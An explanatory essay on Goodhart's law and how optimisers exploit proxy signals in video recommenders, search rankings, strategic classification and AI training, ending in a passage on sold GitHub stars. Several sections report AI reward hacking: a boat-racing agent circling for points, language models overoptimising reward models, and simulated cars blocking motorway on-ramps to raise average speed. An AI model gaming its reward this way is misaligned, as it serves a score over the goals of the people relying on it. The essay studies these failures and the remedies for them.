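# How optimisers exploit the measured signals of recommenders, markets and votes

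## Signals, goals and the processes that optimise them

A company that recommends videos wants its viewers to be satisfied, but it cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it counts something it can observe. YouTube at first took a click as a strong sign that a viewer would be satisfied. By 2011, according to YouTube's own account of its recommendation system, the company had learned that this was wrong. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find only fans in their bedrooms talking about the match.

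Four terms describe a problem that search engines, markets and elections share. The *goal* is what a system exists to achieve, such as useful pages, satisfied viewers or accurate prices, whether or not anyone can measure it. A *proxy signal* is a measured quantity used in place of the goal, such as clicks, links, the price that settles a bet or a count of votes. An *optimiser* is any process that searches for actions that raise a given quantity; it may be a person, a firm, a ranking algorithm or a trained AI system. *Exploitation* means raising the proxy signal, intentionally or not, in a way that does not serve the goal.

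To remedy this, YouTube added watch time to its signal in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The drop is only a rough measure of how many clicks had been of the wrong kind, because people who watch each video for longer also watch fewer videos. Later the company began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counted only the time spent on videos rated four or five, and trained a model to predict the ratings of viewers who had not answered. Each step brought the signal closer to the goal, but a predicted rating is still a stand-in for a real one, which is itself a stand-in for satisfaction. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* reports that Todd Beaupré, who directs growth and discovery at YouTube, said in a September 2026 interview that "No metric on its own is a good indicator of value". Watch time, for instance, also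 rises when a viewer keeps waiting for a payoff that never comes.

Proxies are seldom avoidable. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) attribute this to limits faced by anyone who tries to steer a complex system. Many goals are impractical to observe directly. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi wanted fewer rats in the city. They could not run a continuous census of rats, and a census would not have shown which residents to pay, so they paid for each dead rat and later for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails, but rats without tails began to appear in the streets, and some people bred rats for the bounty. A measure immune to such abuse would have to account for every consequence of every action open to residents, which no real measure does.

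Choosing consistently also requires a single scale, because anyone who always picks the better of two options must put the options in order. A feed, for example, has to put some video at the top. Combining ten signals may improve the score it uses, but the result is still one number that an optimiser can raise.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to base policy on the quantity of money in order to control inflation. Each bank tended to choose the measure of that quantity whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that July, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure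 on it "for control purposes". *A Select Bibliography of Published Research by the Reserve Bank of Australia* identifies his conference paper, published in a 1976 volume, as the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of the paper, has a narrower subject than its later fame suggests. It deals with the approach that the British monetary authorities had adopted in 1971, and calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy".

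In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person retrospective posted online, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have disturbed the old relationships anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the breakdowns seemed most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. Some of that could be chance, because a measure picked for its unusually steady record will often look less steady afterwards. But there is later evidence that targeting itself made a difference. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* summarises a 1985 comparison of developed economies by the economist Andersen, which found that in each country the targeted measure of money related to the economy differently from the untargeted measures.

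The retrospective also connects the law to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. Goodhart thinks the law is a little broader, because authorities that have announced a target want to be seen to hit it and may therefore overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. The party that chose a signal can thus help distort it, as can the parties it measures.

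The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. Under Campbell's law, set out in a 1976 paper that appeared in a journal in 1979, the more a society uses a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will tend to distort the processes it monitors. The last point goes further than Goodhart's claim that a statistical relationship stops being useful, because the schools or police forces being measured also get worse.

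Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but one anecdote comes close to a controlled comparison. People in Chicago distrusted the voting figures despite elaborate precautions to protect the count, yet trusted the census, which had almost no such protection. Campbell's explanation was that votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. On this view, how a number is used matters more than how easy it is to fake. Campbell did not think corruption was inevitable. The census and the cost-of-living index seemed fairly resistant to it, and the paper urged researchers to find out why.

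Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", a sentence written by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. It appears in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on the audit of British universities, where she discusses Keith Hoskin's earlier work on the history of accountability. Her wording is easier to remember than Goodhart's, but also much more sweeping. Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse under pressure, which allows for some measures to remain reliable.

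### People respond to being measured

A published ranking of schools can change the schools it ranks. Espeland and Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* uses media rankings of law schools to study reactivity, the tendency of people to behave differently because they are being evaluated. Reactivity distinguishes social systems from other systems in which proxies drift away from their goals. John and colleagues find such drift in peacocks' plumage and in the brain's reward signals too, but voters, traders and website owners can find out what the system counts and quickly act on that knowledge.

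The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would set off activity that changed the outcome it was forecasting. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) discusses his argument and calls such influence performativity. It can make a prediction more accurate or less accurate. If a recommender predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to click, which helps make the prediction true. But if a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

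Morgenstern took this to rule out economic forecasting with the tools of theory and statistics alone. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose a traffic service forecasts that a share *p* of drivers will use a bridge, and the share who then use it is *R*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*. A forecast of 0.8 puts off so many drivers that only 0.32 use the bridge, but a forecast of 0.5 produces exactly 0.5. The general argument assumes only that *R* has no jumps and that both the forecast and the outcome lie between 0 and 1. The curve of *R* must then meet the line on which outcome equals forecast, and the forecast at that point comes true when published.

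An accurate forecast may still be a poor sign of success. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model which affects the people it predicts has two ways to reduce its errors. One is *learning*, which means fitting people's behaviour as it is now. The other is *steering*, which means shifting that behaviour until it is easier to predict. If φ is the model in use, θ its replacement, and *D*(φ) and *D*(θ) the data that people generate under each, then the error of θ after its release splits as follows:

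Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) = Risk(θ, *D*(φ)) + [Risk(θ, *D*(θ)) − Risk(θ, *D*(φ))]

The first term on the right measures how well θ fits people as φ left them, and the bracket measures what θ gains or loses by changing them. An operator who looks only at the total on the left cannot tell which of the two has improved. Retraining on fresh data may not help, because it can settle on a model that is the best possible one for the data its own deployment produces. The operator cannot tell from those data that a different model might do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this condition to an echo chamber.

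This kind of influence is not always a defect. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical forecast meant to prevent the illness it predicts. Whether steering counts as exploitation depends on the goal, which can't be inferred from the error rate.

### Where the optimiser sits

The optimiser may be the *operator*, who runs the system and pursues the proxy signal directly. *Bonsai* (2025) describes most social media platforms as training classifiers to estimate how likely a user is to click on, watch or comment on a post, and ranking posts mainly by those estimates. Such recorded behaviour is usually called engagement, and maximising it often conflicts with what users say they want. This can happen without any deception, because the operator is good at hitting a target that only roughly matches the goal. The operator can also choose another target, as YouTube did,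 if it is prepared to lose some views.

The optimiser may instead be a *participant*, who supplies part of the signal but does not choose it. Search engines have treated links to a page as evidence that it is worth reading; Google's PageRank algorithm is the classic example. A link farm is a group of websites that exist to provide such links. The search engine's operator may be pursuing a sensible signal in good faith and still get bad results, because the incoming data are false. Choosing a better signal helps only until participants learn to produce that one too.

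The optimiser may also be a *learned agent*, a system whose behaviour comes from training on a reward or on feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer. These positions can overlap. Operators often use a learned agent to rank a feed, and a newspaper that pays its reporters by the click is an operator to them and a participant on the platform that carries its stories.

Many learned agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and it repeats this perhaps millions of times. Its choices are close to random at first, but an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the agent to make actions followed by higher reward more likely. The adjustments are usually based on the total reward over many steps, often with later steps counting somewhat less, so the agent can learn to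 accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. A designer chooses what earns reward, such as points in a game, a trader's profit or people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, but not what the agent will do to earn it. The reward is the only information about the goal that the procedure uses.

The standard illustration comes from 2016, when Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained to score points in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. According to *Photons = Tokens* (2026), the agent learned to circle through a group of targets that kept reappearing. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored higher than any strategy that completed the course. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI systems trained to follow instructions behave in similar ways. A racing game cannot establish that, but it does show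 that training can produce this behaviour with only a score that differs slightly from the goal and enough attempts to find the difference.

An optimiser can exploit a signal without intending to cheat. John and colleagues make this point about optimisers in general, and put "gamed" in quotation marks even for people, who may only be responding sensibly to incentives. Selection alone can produce the same result. On a video site that promotes whatever attracts clicks, for example, a thousand people might title their videos according to taste, and a few of the titles might be misleading by accident. The misleading titles rise, newcomers copy what they see at the top, and the front page soon fills with such titles, although no one set out to deceive viewers. John and colleagues stress that the divergence between proxy and goal is often only partial, and that some proxies remain informative even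 while everybody inflates them.

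## Why optimising a proxy separates it from its goal

A signal can track its goal less closely and still be worth following. The danger is *proxy failure*, where raising the signal further makes the goal worse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a signal can diverge from its goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together, but only some of them can make a signal harmful to follow rather than just less useful.

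### Four ways to come apart

The *regressional* variant comes from noise. Suppose a country ranks its schools by one year's test results, and each school's score is its quality plus luck. The top school is probably good, but it probably also had a lucky year. If quality and luck are independent and normally distributed, each with an average of zero, then

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(luck))

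With equal variances the fraction is one half, so a school that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the variance of luck is three times that of quality, the expected quality is only 1. Every inexact signal contains some error, so no choice of signal avoids this effect entirely. But the effect does not cause proxy failure by itself, because in the formula a higher score always means higher expected quality. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a reference article on AI alignment, credits Garrabrant with the observation that picking the highest score is still the best strategy in such a case.

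That reassurance depends on every estimate being equally noisy. Arbital's article gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. None of the estimates is biased, yet about nine times in ten the highest one belongs to a losing action, because one large overestimate is enough. A ranking that mixes tiny schools with large ones has the same weakness, since a few high-scoring pupils can put a tiny school at the top.

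Rare but enormous errors also do damage. Suppose scores match quality exactly, except that a clerical mistake adds 100 to one score in a thousand. A school that scores 3 almost certainly deserves it. In a ranking of ten thousand schools, though, the top score almost certainly belongs to one of the ten or so mistakes, so selecting the top scorer gives the best of about ten schools instead of the best of ten thousand. *Take Goodhart Seriously* reports more generally that as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme quality, strict selection on the signal first becomes useless and then harmful, so that stricter selection lowers the expected value of the goal.

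In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the signal into a range where nobody has checked it against the goal. Suppose a firm notices that among staff who work 35 to 45 hours a week, those with longer hours get more done. If it promotes people by hours, some will soon work 80, which is far outside the range its records cover. The firm may have mistaken a short stretch of a curve for a straight line, or exhaustion may change how people work. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate cases. Better data from the ordinary range might reveal the curve, but not a change that happens only beyond that range.

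The *causal* variant arises when someone acts on the signal, or on something connected to it, and breaks its link with the goal. Marks in two tests usually rise and fall together, partly because some students are good at tests in general. A teacher who trains that general skill raises both marks, but afterwards one mark is a weaker guide to the other. A teacher who rewrites the grades raises them without affecting learning. The link can break even when the person acting understands it perfectly. For example, a planner who chooses a site for its wind speed and then fills it with windmills will slow the wind. The performativity of forecasts is closely related.

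The *adversarial* variant requires other people with goals of their own. Arbital's examples are accountants who arrange a bank's balance sheet to show the largest capital reserves the rules allow, and programmers at IBM, which once paid them by the line of code. Manheim and Garrabrant call the response to such incentives a cobra effect, after a story, which they describe as "supposed", about a bounty on cobras in colonial India. The Hanoi rat bounty has the same structure and is better documented. In computer science, the study of how to design rules for people who adapt to them is called strategic classification.

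Manheim and Garrabrant also model an adversary who falsifies nothing. To apply their equations to news, suppose an editor wants newsworthy stories but is also swayed by good writing. The editor scores each story as *G* + *X*, where *G* is newsworthiness and *X* is polish. A public relations firm chooses which stories to send, and selects for *A* × *X*, where *A* is how far a story favours its client. The firm therefore sends polished stories that flatter the client and clumsy stories that criticise it. Together these stories look balanced, but most of the ones the editor picks flatter the client.

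### When the signal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a signal that has no noise or adversaries and whose only fault is that it is incomplete. They describe the world by a list of features, such as the diversity of a feed or the well-being of its users. The goal *U* rises with every feature. Because resources are limited, a cost function *C* also rises with every feature, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are feasible. Each feature has a lower bound. The proxy rises with the features it includes and does not depend on the others. An optimiser changes the world in small steps until the proxy is as high as possible.

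Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted feature ends at its floor. If an omitted feature were still above its floor, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Spending those resources on a counted feature would raise the proxy, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum and the process would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply this to a recommender with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The goal is their sum, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best possible state gives each feature 5, for a total of 20. The designers count only revenue and engagement quality, because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the counted features start at 2 each and the omitted ones at 6 each, for a total of 16, and no feature can fall below 0.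 This starting state is below the limit, so the optimiser can at first raise revenue and quality without lowering the others, and the total climbs to about 19.5. After that, it can raise them further only by lowering the omitted features. The total reaches 20 when all four features equal 5, then falls. At the end, revenue and quality are about 7.1 each, the omitted features are at 0, and the total is 14.1, which is less than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the total eventually falls whichever two features the designers count.

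Ending at the floor is not always a disaster, because some floors are high enough to be acceptable. To show when harm follows, they add a condition called compactness. For any level of the goal, the set of states that reach it and satisfy *C* ≤ 0, ignoring the floors, must be closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must either violate *C* ≤ 0 or push the goal below that level. This tends to hold when each further unit of a feature raises *C* by more than the last, or adds less to the goal. Their main theorem is that, under compactness, optimising the proxy will eventually push the goal below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough floor. The result holds for any optimisation algorithm.

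### Starting points and floors

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Sven Neth, 2026) shows how much the proviso about floors matters, using two features, *x* and *y*, which might be happiness and beauty. The goal is *x* + *y*, the constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0. The best state the constraint allows has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If beauty is hard to measure and the proxy is *x* alone, the optimiser pushes *y* down to 0. That leaves 2^*x* = 19, so *x* and the total are both about 4.25.

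Whether this counts as harm depends on the starting state. It is a clear loss from (3, 3), where the total is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where the total is 4. The first two rows of the table give Neth's figures, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to different floors.

| Start (*x*, *y*) | Floor for *y* | End (*x*, *y*) | Goal at start | Goal at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 6 | 4.25 |
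| (2, 2) | 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | −5 | (4.32, −5) | 4 | −0.68 |
| (3, 3) | 2.5 | (3.84, 2.5) | 6 | 6.34 |

In the third row the optimiser gives up five more units of *y* to gain 0.07 of *x*, because the proxy does not penalise the loss of *y*. In the fourth row a high floor prevents such trades, and optimising the proxy leaves the world better off than before, even though the proxy is incomplete.

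Compactness holds in all four rows, but only two end in harm. Neth therefore considers the condition too weak to explain proxy failure. He also thinks it is too strong, because it excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we replace the total *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + *e*^−(*x*+*y*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This function ranks every state as before, and optimising *x* leads to the same corner, but compactness now fails. Since compactness can change when nothing has become better or worse, it is unlikely to explain the harm.

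Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that at least one omitted feature is above its floor in every feasible state where the goal is at its highest. Optimising the proxy sends all omitted features to their floors, so under this condition it cannot reach any of those states. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted feature is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. Under this condition, optimising the proxy must end in a state worse than the current one. In the example with floors at 0, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point, but Actual Balance holds only from (3, 3).

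Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because the first theorem already puts the optimiser at the floor. It is still useful because an operator can apply it by checking whether the things the signal leaves out are in decent shape today and whether losing one of them entirely would outweigh any possible gain in the rest. These checks require only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a numerical scale for the goal. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. More papers could perhaps make up for a slight loss of significance, but no number of papers would make up for losing it altogether.

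In this example, optimising *x* falls short of the best state by about 2.4, so finding the true goal and optimising it directly would be worthwhile if doing so used up less value than that. Compared with the status quo, optimising *x* loses 1.75 from (3, 3) and gains 0.25 from (2, 2). All these results describe where an optimiser ends up, not how soon it gets there. Neth points out that the model also leaves out strategic behaviour and mostly ignores uncertainty.

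A proxy can also fail without omitting anything, if it rewards a means as well as the end. Suppose a charity earns 20 points for every well it digs and one point for each month with money in the bank, and each well empties its account for two years. Digging wells averages less than one point a month, so the charity scores higher by keeping the money and never digging. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, a 2025 paper on this problem, includes a similar case in which the highest average reward comes from staying at an intermediate stage for ever, even though the final stage earns a far larger reward.

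### Measured curves

Researchers have also measured the rise and fall that these models predict. The best-known curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied language models trained to score well on a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to predict which answers the large one would score higher, optimised answers against the smaller models, and measured how the large model's score changed.

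In their simplest method, called best-of-*n*, the language model produces *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. They also used reinforcement learning. They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the old one. The large model's score, *R*, followed two simple curves:

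best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here α sets the initial gain and β the later damage. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data both gave better results. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same distance.

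Regression to the mean can't explain the fall, because under the school formula the goal keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They did not expect the models of 2022 to be able to manipulate the signal deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold once models could. The curves also don't measure any gap between the large reward model's scores and real people's judgements.

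*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these curves to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It fits the reinforcement-learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to represent the goal. Overoptimisation therefore does not depend on having an explicit score to exploit. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate it.

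Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With *M* comparisons to learn from and a limit *K* on the divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

An operator should therefore let *K* grow in step with log *M*, because a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, judged by a 70-billion-parameter reward model instead of people. The predicted form explained at least 97 per cent of the variation when all the comparisons were correct, and about 95 or 96 per cent when a third were wrong. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by only about 40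 per cent.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that people choose proxies despite these failures because a typical proxy tracks the goal in the situations its designer had in mind. They call a signal a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, the *base policy*. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the signal achieves less of the goal than the base policy would. Like Actual Balance, this definition measures harm against the status quo.

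In one test, Laidlaw and colleagues simulated a motorway on which a few automated cars help regulate traffic. The goal is to keep total commuting time low, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with lower commuting times. When the automated cars were trained to raise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. The score for the goal dropped from −2,280 under ordinary driving to −57,380. Optimising the proxy also did worse than ordinary behaviour in simulations of pandemic policy and insulin dosing, in the training of a language model, and in a small game about watering tomatoes.

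Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study how much worse this problem becomes as optimisers grow more capable. A robot running an untrained program falls over and does no harm, but a supremely capable robot pursuing an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world. They prove that such an optimiser's proxy must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about the goal to keep the result above a chosen safety threshold. Here *D* grows with the gap between the threshold and the usual result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The bound divides by *p* because a good outcome may be out of reach, so the optimiser needs a contingency plan.

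How alarming this is depends on the numbers. If the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary objective yields 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues expect far more extreme values, because specifying a single outcome in their coding agent example might take terabytes. But their main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, and they relax this only to let similar outcomes share a value. Human preferences have much more structure than that. The theorem is therefore better evidence that great competence can make an incomplete objective dangerous than it is of the size of the danger.

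### Limiting optimisation and combining signals

If the goal rises before it falls, an operator can try to stop optimising near the peak. Marklund and colleagues show that this is possible in principle, in a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, beats the best policy chosen without that information, as long as some policies chosen that way turn out better than others. The proof doesn't specify how much optimisation is right.

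One way to set a limit is to stay close to familiar behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove the following, with both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

gain in goal ≥ (1/*r*) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

Here *r* is the correlation between proxy and goal, and χ² measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the usual ones. Suppose *r* is 0.8 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2. If χ² is 4, the goal must have risen by at least 1. If χ² is 25, the lower bound is −1.25, so the goal may have fallen.

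In all five of their tests, penalising such departures produced a better result than the base policy. On the motorway, the score improved from −2,280 to −1,150. But these results use the best penalty strength for each test, which could only be found by looking at the true goal, and an operator usually cannot see that. The choice of what to penalise also matters. If a policy gives slightly less insulin each time, each dose looks almost normal, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. A penalty on unusual doses may miss this, even though a penalty on unusual glucose levels catches it. Gao and colleagues penalised unusual answers from a language model and found that the penalty did no more for the goal than stopping early.

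Neth's version, "chill optimization", needs less mathematics. It means choosing the best available proxy, optimising it, and stopping if things start getting worse. This requires only a sense of which way the goal is moving, though even that can be hard to get when harm arrives late or when a natural disaster would have lowered the goal anyway. An AI optimiser must also allow people to switch it off. Arbital's article warns that a powerful optimiser may find a loophole in any formal definition of mild optimisation.

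Another approach is to hold fixed the features that the proxy omits. In Neth's example, an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) and must keep *y* at 3 will stop at (3.58, 3), with a total of 6.58, very close to the best possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the designers revise the proxy as they go. They prove that this reaches the best state if the proxy at each step covers the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, and all other features stay fixed. Neth objects that the designers would have to measure every feature and its importance, and that the difficulty of doing so was their reason for using a proxy.

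Operators can also combine several signals, which works well against noise. For example, a school's score might be the average of four tests, each affected by independent luck that varies as much as quality does. A score of 4 then implies an expected quality of 3.2, compared with 2 for a single test. Averaging does not reduce errors that the tests share, such as a bias towards pupils with private tutors.

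Multiplying signals guards against neglecting any one of them. Suppose a school has ten units of effort to divide between two measured subjects. Adding the signals gives the same score whether the school splits its effort evenly or puts it all into one subject, while multiplying them gives 25 for the even split and 0 for the single subject. But a product protects only the subjects it includes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to any continuous score that rises with each counted feature, as a product does when all its factors are positive. If music is not measured, the school can still raise its score by moving time from music to the measured subjects.

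## Search rankings, citations and reviews

Search engines judge pages largely by material that website owners themselves put on the web, so an owner who wants a higher ranking can often supply the evidence directly. By contrast, a school that wants better marks in the measured subjects at least has to teach them.

PageRank, Google's first ranking method, treats a link as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote counts for more when it comes from a page that has itself collected strong votes. One way to picture the calculation is to imagine a reader who browses for ever. On each page the reader usually follows one of the links, picked at random, but sometimes jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time that the reader spends there:

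PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/*L*(*q*)

*N* is the number of pages on the web, *d* is the chance of following a link (usually 0.85), and the sum covers every page *q* that links to *p*. The formula divides each linking page's rank equally among its *L*(*q*) links.

At first, hardly anyone made links to influence search rankings. People linked to pages they found useful, and the links recorded those judgements. Once site owners learned that links brought visitors, they had a reason to make links whether or not the pages were useful. Suppose an owner creates 100 pages that link only to one main page, which links back to all of them, and nobody else links to any of the 101. Together these pages have the same PageRank as 101 average pages, but the main page alone has about 46 times the average. Since pages cost almost nothing to make, the owner can repeat this on any scale. This is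 why link farms worked, and why Google added other signals and penalties for link schemes.

### What changes when people know the algorithm

This pattern is *optimisation by proxy*, a case of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The algorithm has too little computing power to judge quality directly, so it relies on a proxy signal, and people who control some of the data exploit that signal. Pages that have the signal but lack the quality are false positives, and their share grows for two reasons.

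Bayes' rule shows both. It gives the chance that a page with many links is good:

P(good | links) = P(links | good) × P(good) / P(links)

Suppose that 10 per cent of pages are good, and that 80 per cent of good pages and 5 per cent of poor ones have many links. A page with many links is then good 64 per cent of the time. If the owners of poor pages make links until 30 per cent of their pages have many, the figure drops to 23 per cent. The ranking algorithm also changes which pages exist, because search traffic is worth money and people write new pages just to attract it and show advertisements. If these pages reduce the share of good pages from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the figure falls further, to 5 per cent. An engineer who checked only how well links separate good pages from poor ones would miss this second change, because it lowers the prior, P(good), which the engineer may have assumed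 was fixed.

A search engine has to judge billions of pages and can use very little computing time on each, while someone promoting a single page can work on it for weeks. Keeping the algorithm secret helps only a little, because outsiders can alter a page and see whether it rises in the rankings. They can also try risky tricks on throwaway sites before using them on valuable ones. But the search engine can change its rules without warning or remove a site altogether, which is a serious threat to an established business. Adding more signals makes manipulation harder, but it drives out amateurs first, which leaves the remaining professionals with less competition.

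Search engines also log which results people click and whether they soon return to try another. Engineers can use these logs to spot a manipulated page after it has risen in the rankings, and to test whether a different algorithm would have served past users better. An advantage of this signal is that it comes from readers rather than site owners. Genuine readers vastly outnumber fake ones for a popular search, but a few automated visitors could dominate the record for an obscure phrase. Even genuine clicks are an imperfect sign of satisfaction, as YouTube found.

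People would have little reason to make a convincing fake if it took as much work and money as a good page. How much they fake therefore depends largely on how difficult and expensive it is to raise the signal dishonestly.

### The cost of faking

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The first player publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and wants to accept those who deserved it before they changed anything. The second sees the rule and makes the least costly change to what the first player observes that will get them accepted, provided acceptance is worth more than the change costs. In the paper's example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

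Suppose the school wants pupils with a true score of at least 10, and a place is worth the effort of faking up to 5 points. If the school sets its bar at 10, everyone with a true score of 5 or above gets in. If it raises the bar to 15, it admits only the pupils it wants, but those with true scores below 15 have to fake points to win a place they already deserve.

The table assumes that true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20.

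| Bar | Lowest true score that gets in | Unqualified people admitted, as a share of all applicants | Average cost to a qualified applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25% | 0 |
| 12 | 7 | 15% | 0.20 |
| 15 | 10 | 0% | 1.25 |

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the cost in the last column the *social burden*. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any institution that becomes more accurate than it would be with the naive bar also increases this burden. They argue that most institutions should choose something between the two extremes. In the table, for example, moving the bar from 10 to 12 removes two-fifths of the mistakes and imposes less than a sixth of the full burden.

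The burden can also fall unevenly. If faking a point costs some applicants 2 instead of 1, a bar of 15 makes faking worthwhile only for those of them with a true score of at least 12.5. Those between 10 and 12.5 are qualified, but they either lose their place or spend more than it is worth. They would all have got in with the bar at 10. Milli and colleagues show that this kind of gap widens as the institution makes its rule more robust. They point out that creditworthy Americans already open extra credit lines, for example, just to improve their credit scores.

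Real decisions involve many features, and some are harder to fake than others. Hardt and colleagues show that choosing whom to accept stays manageable if each profile has a difficulty score and the effort of moving to a harder profile equals the difference in scores. The best rule is then to accept people whose profiles score above a threshold, and a fairly small set of labelled examples is enough to find a nearly optimal one. Without this structure, even finding a close approximation to the best rule can be computationally intractable.

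The researchers tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some edits hurt a spammer more than others. Removing the link from a message meant to spread malware, for example, leaves the message with little use. The researchers built rough estimates of this harm into their classifier, and it beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and the estimates were very inaccurate. This is encouraging, but the gaming was simulated using a model of spammers' behaviour, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would adapt.

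The model also assumes that participants know the rule exactly, an assumption that *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) identifies throughout this line of research. This is unrealistic for search engines, though Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy offers lasting protection, since people can learn a rule from the decisions it produces. The model also treats all effort as wasted, but a pupil who raises a test score by studying has learned something. An institution can therefore improve its signal either by making it harder to fake or by choosing one that people can raise most easily by doing what the institution wants.

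### Stars and citations for sale

GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source software, lets users star projects they like. Programmers use star counts to choose software, and some investors use them to judge start-ups. Giving a star is free, like voting on a public leaderboard of AI models. A web search turns up about a dozen sellers of stars.

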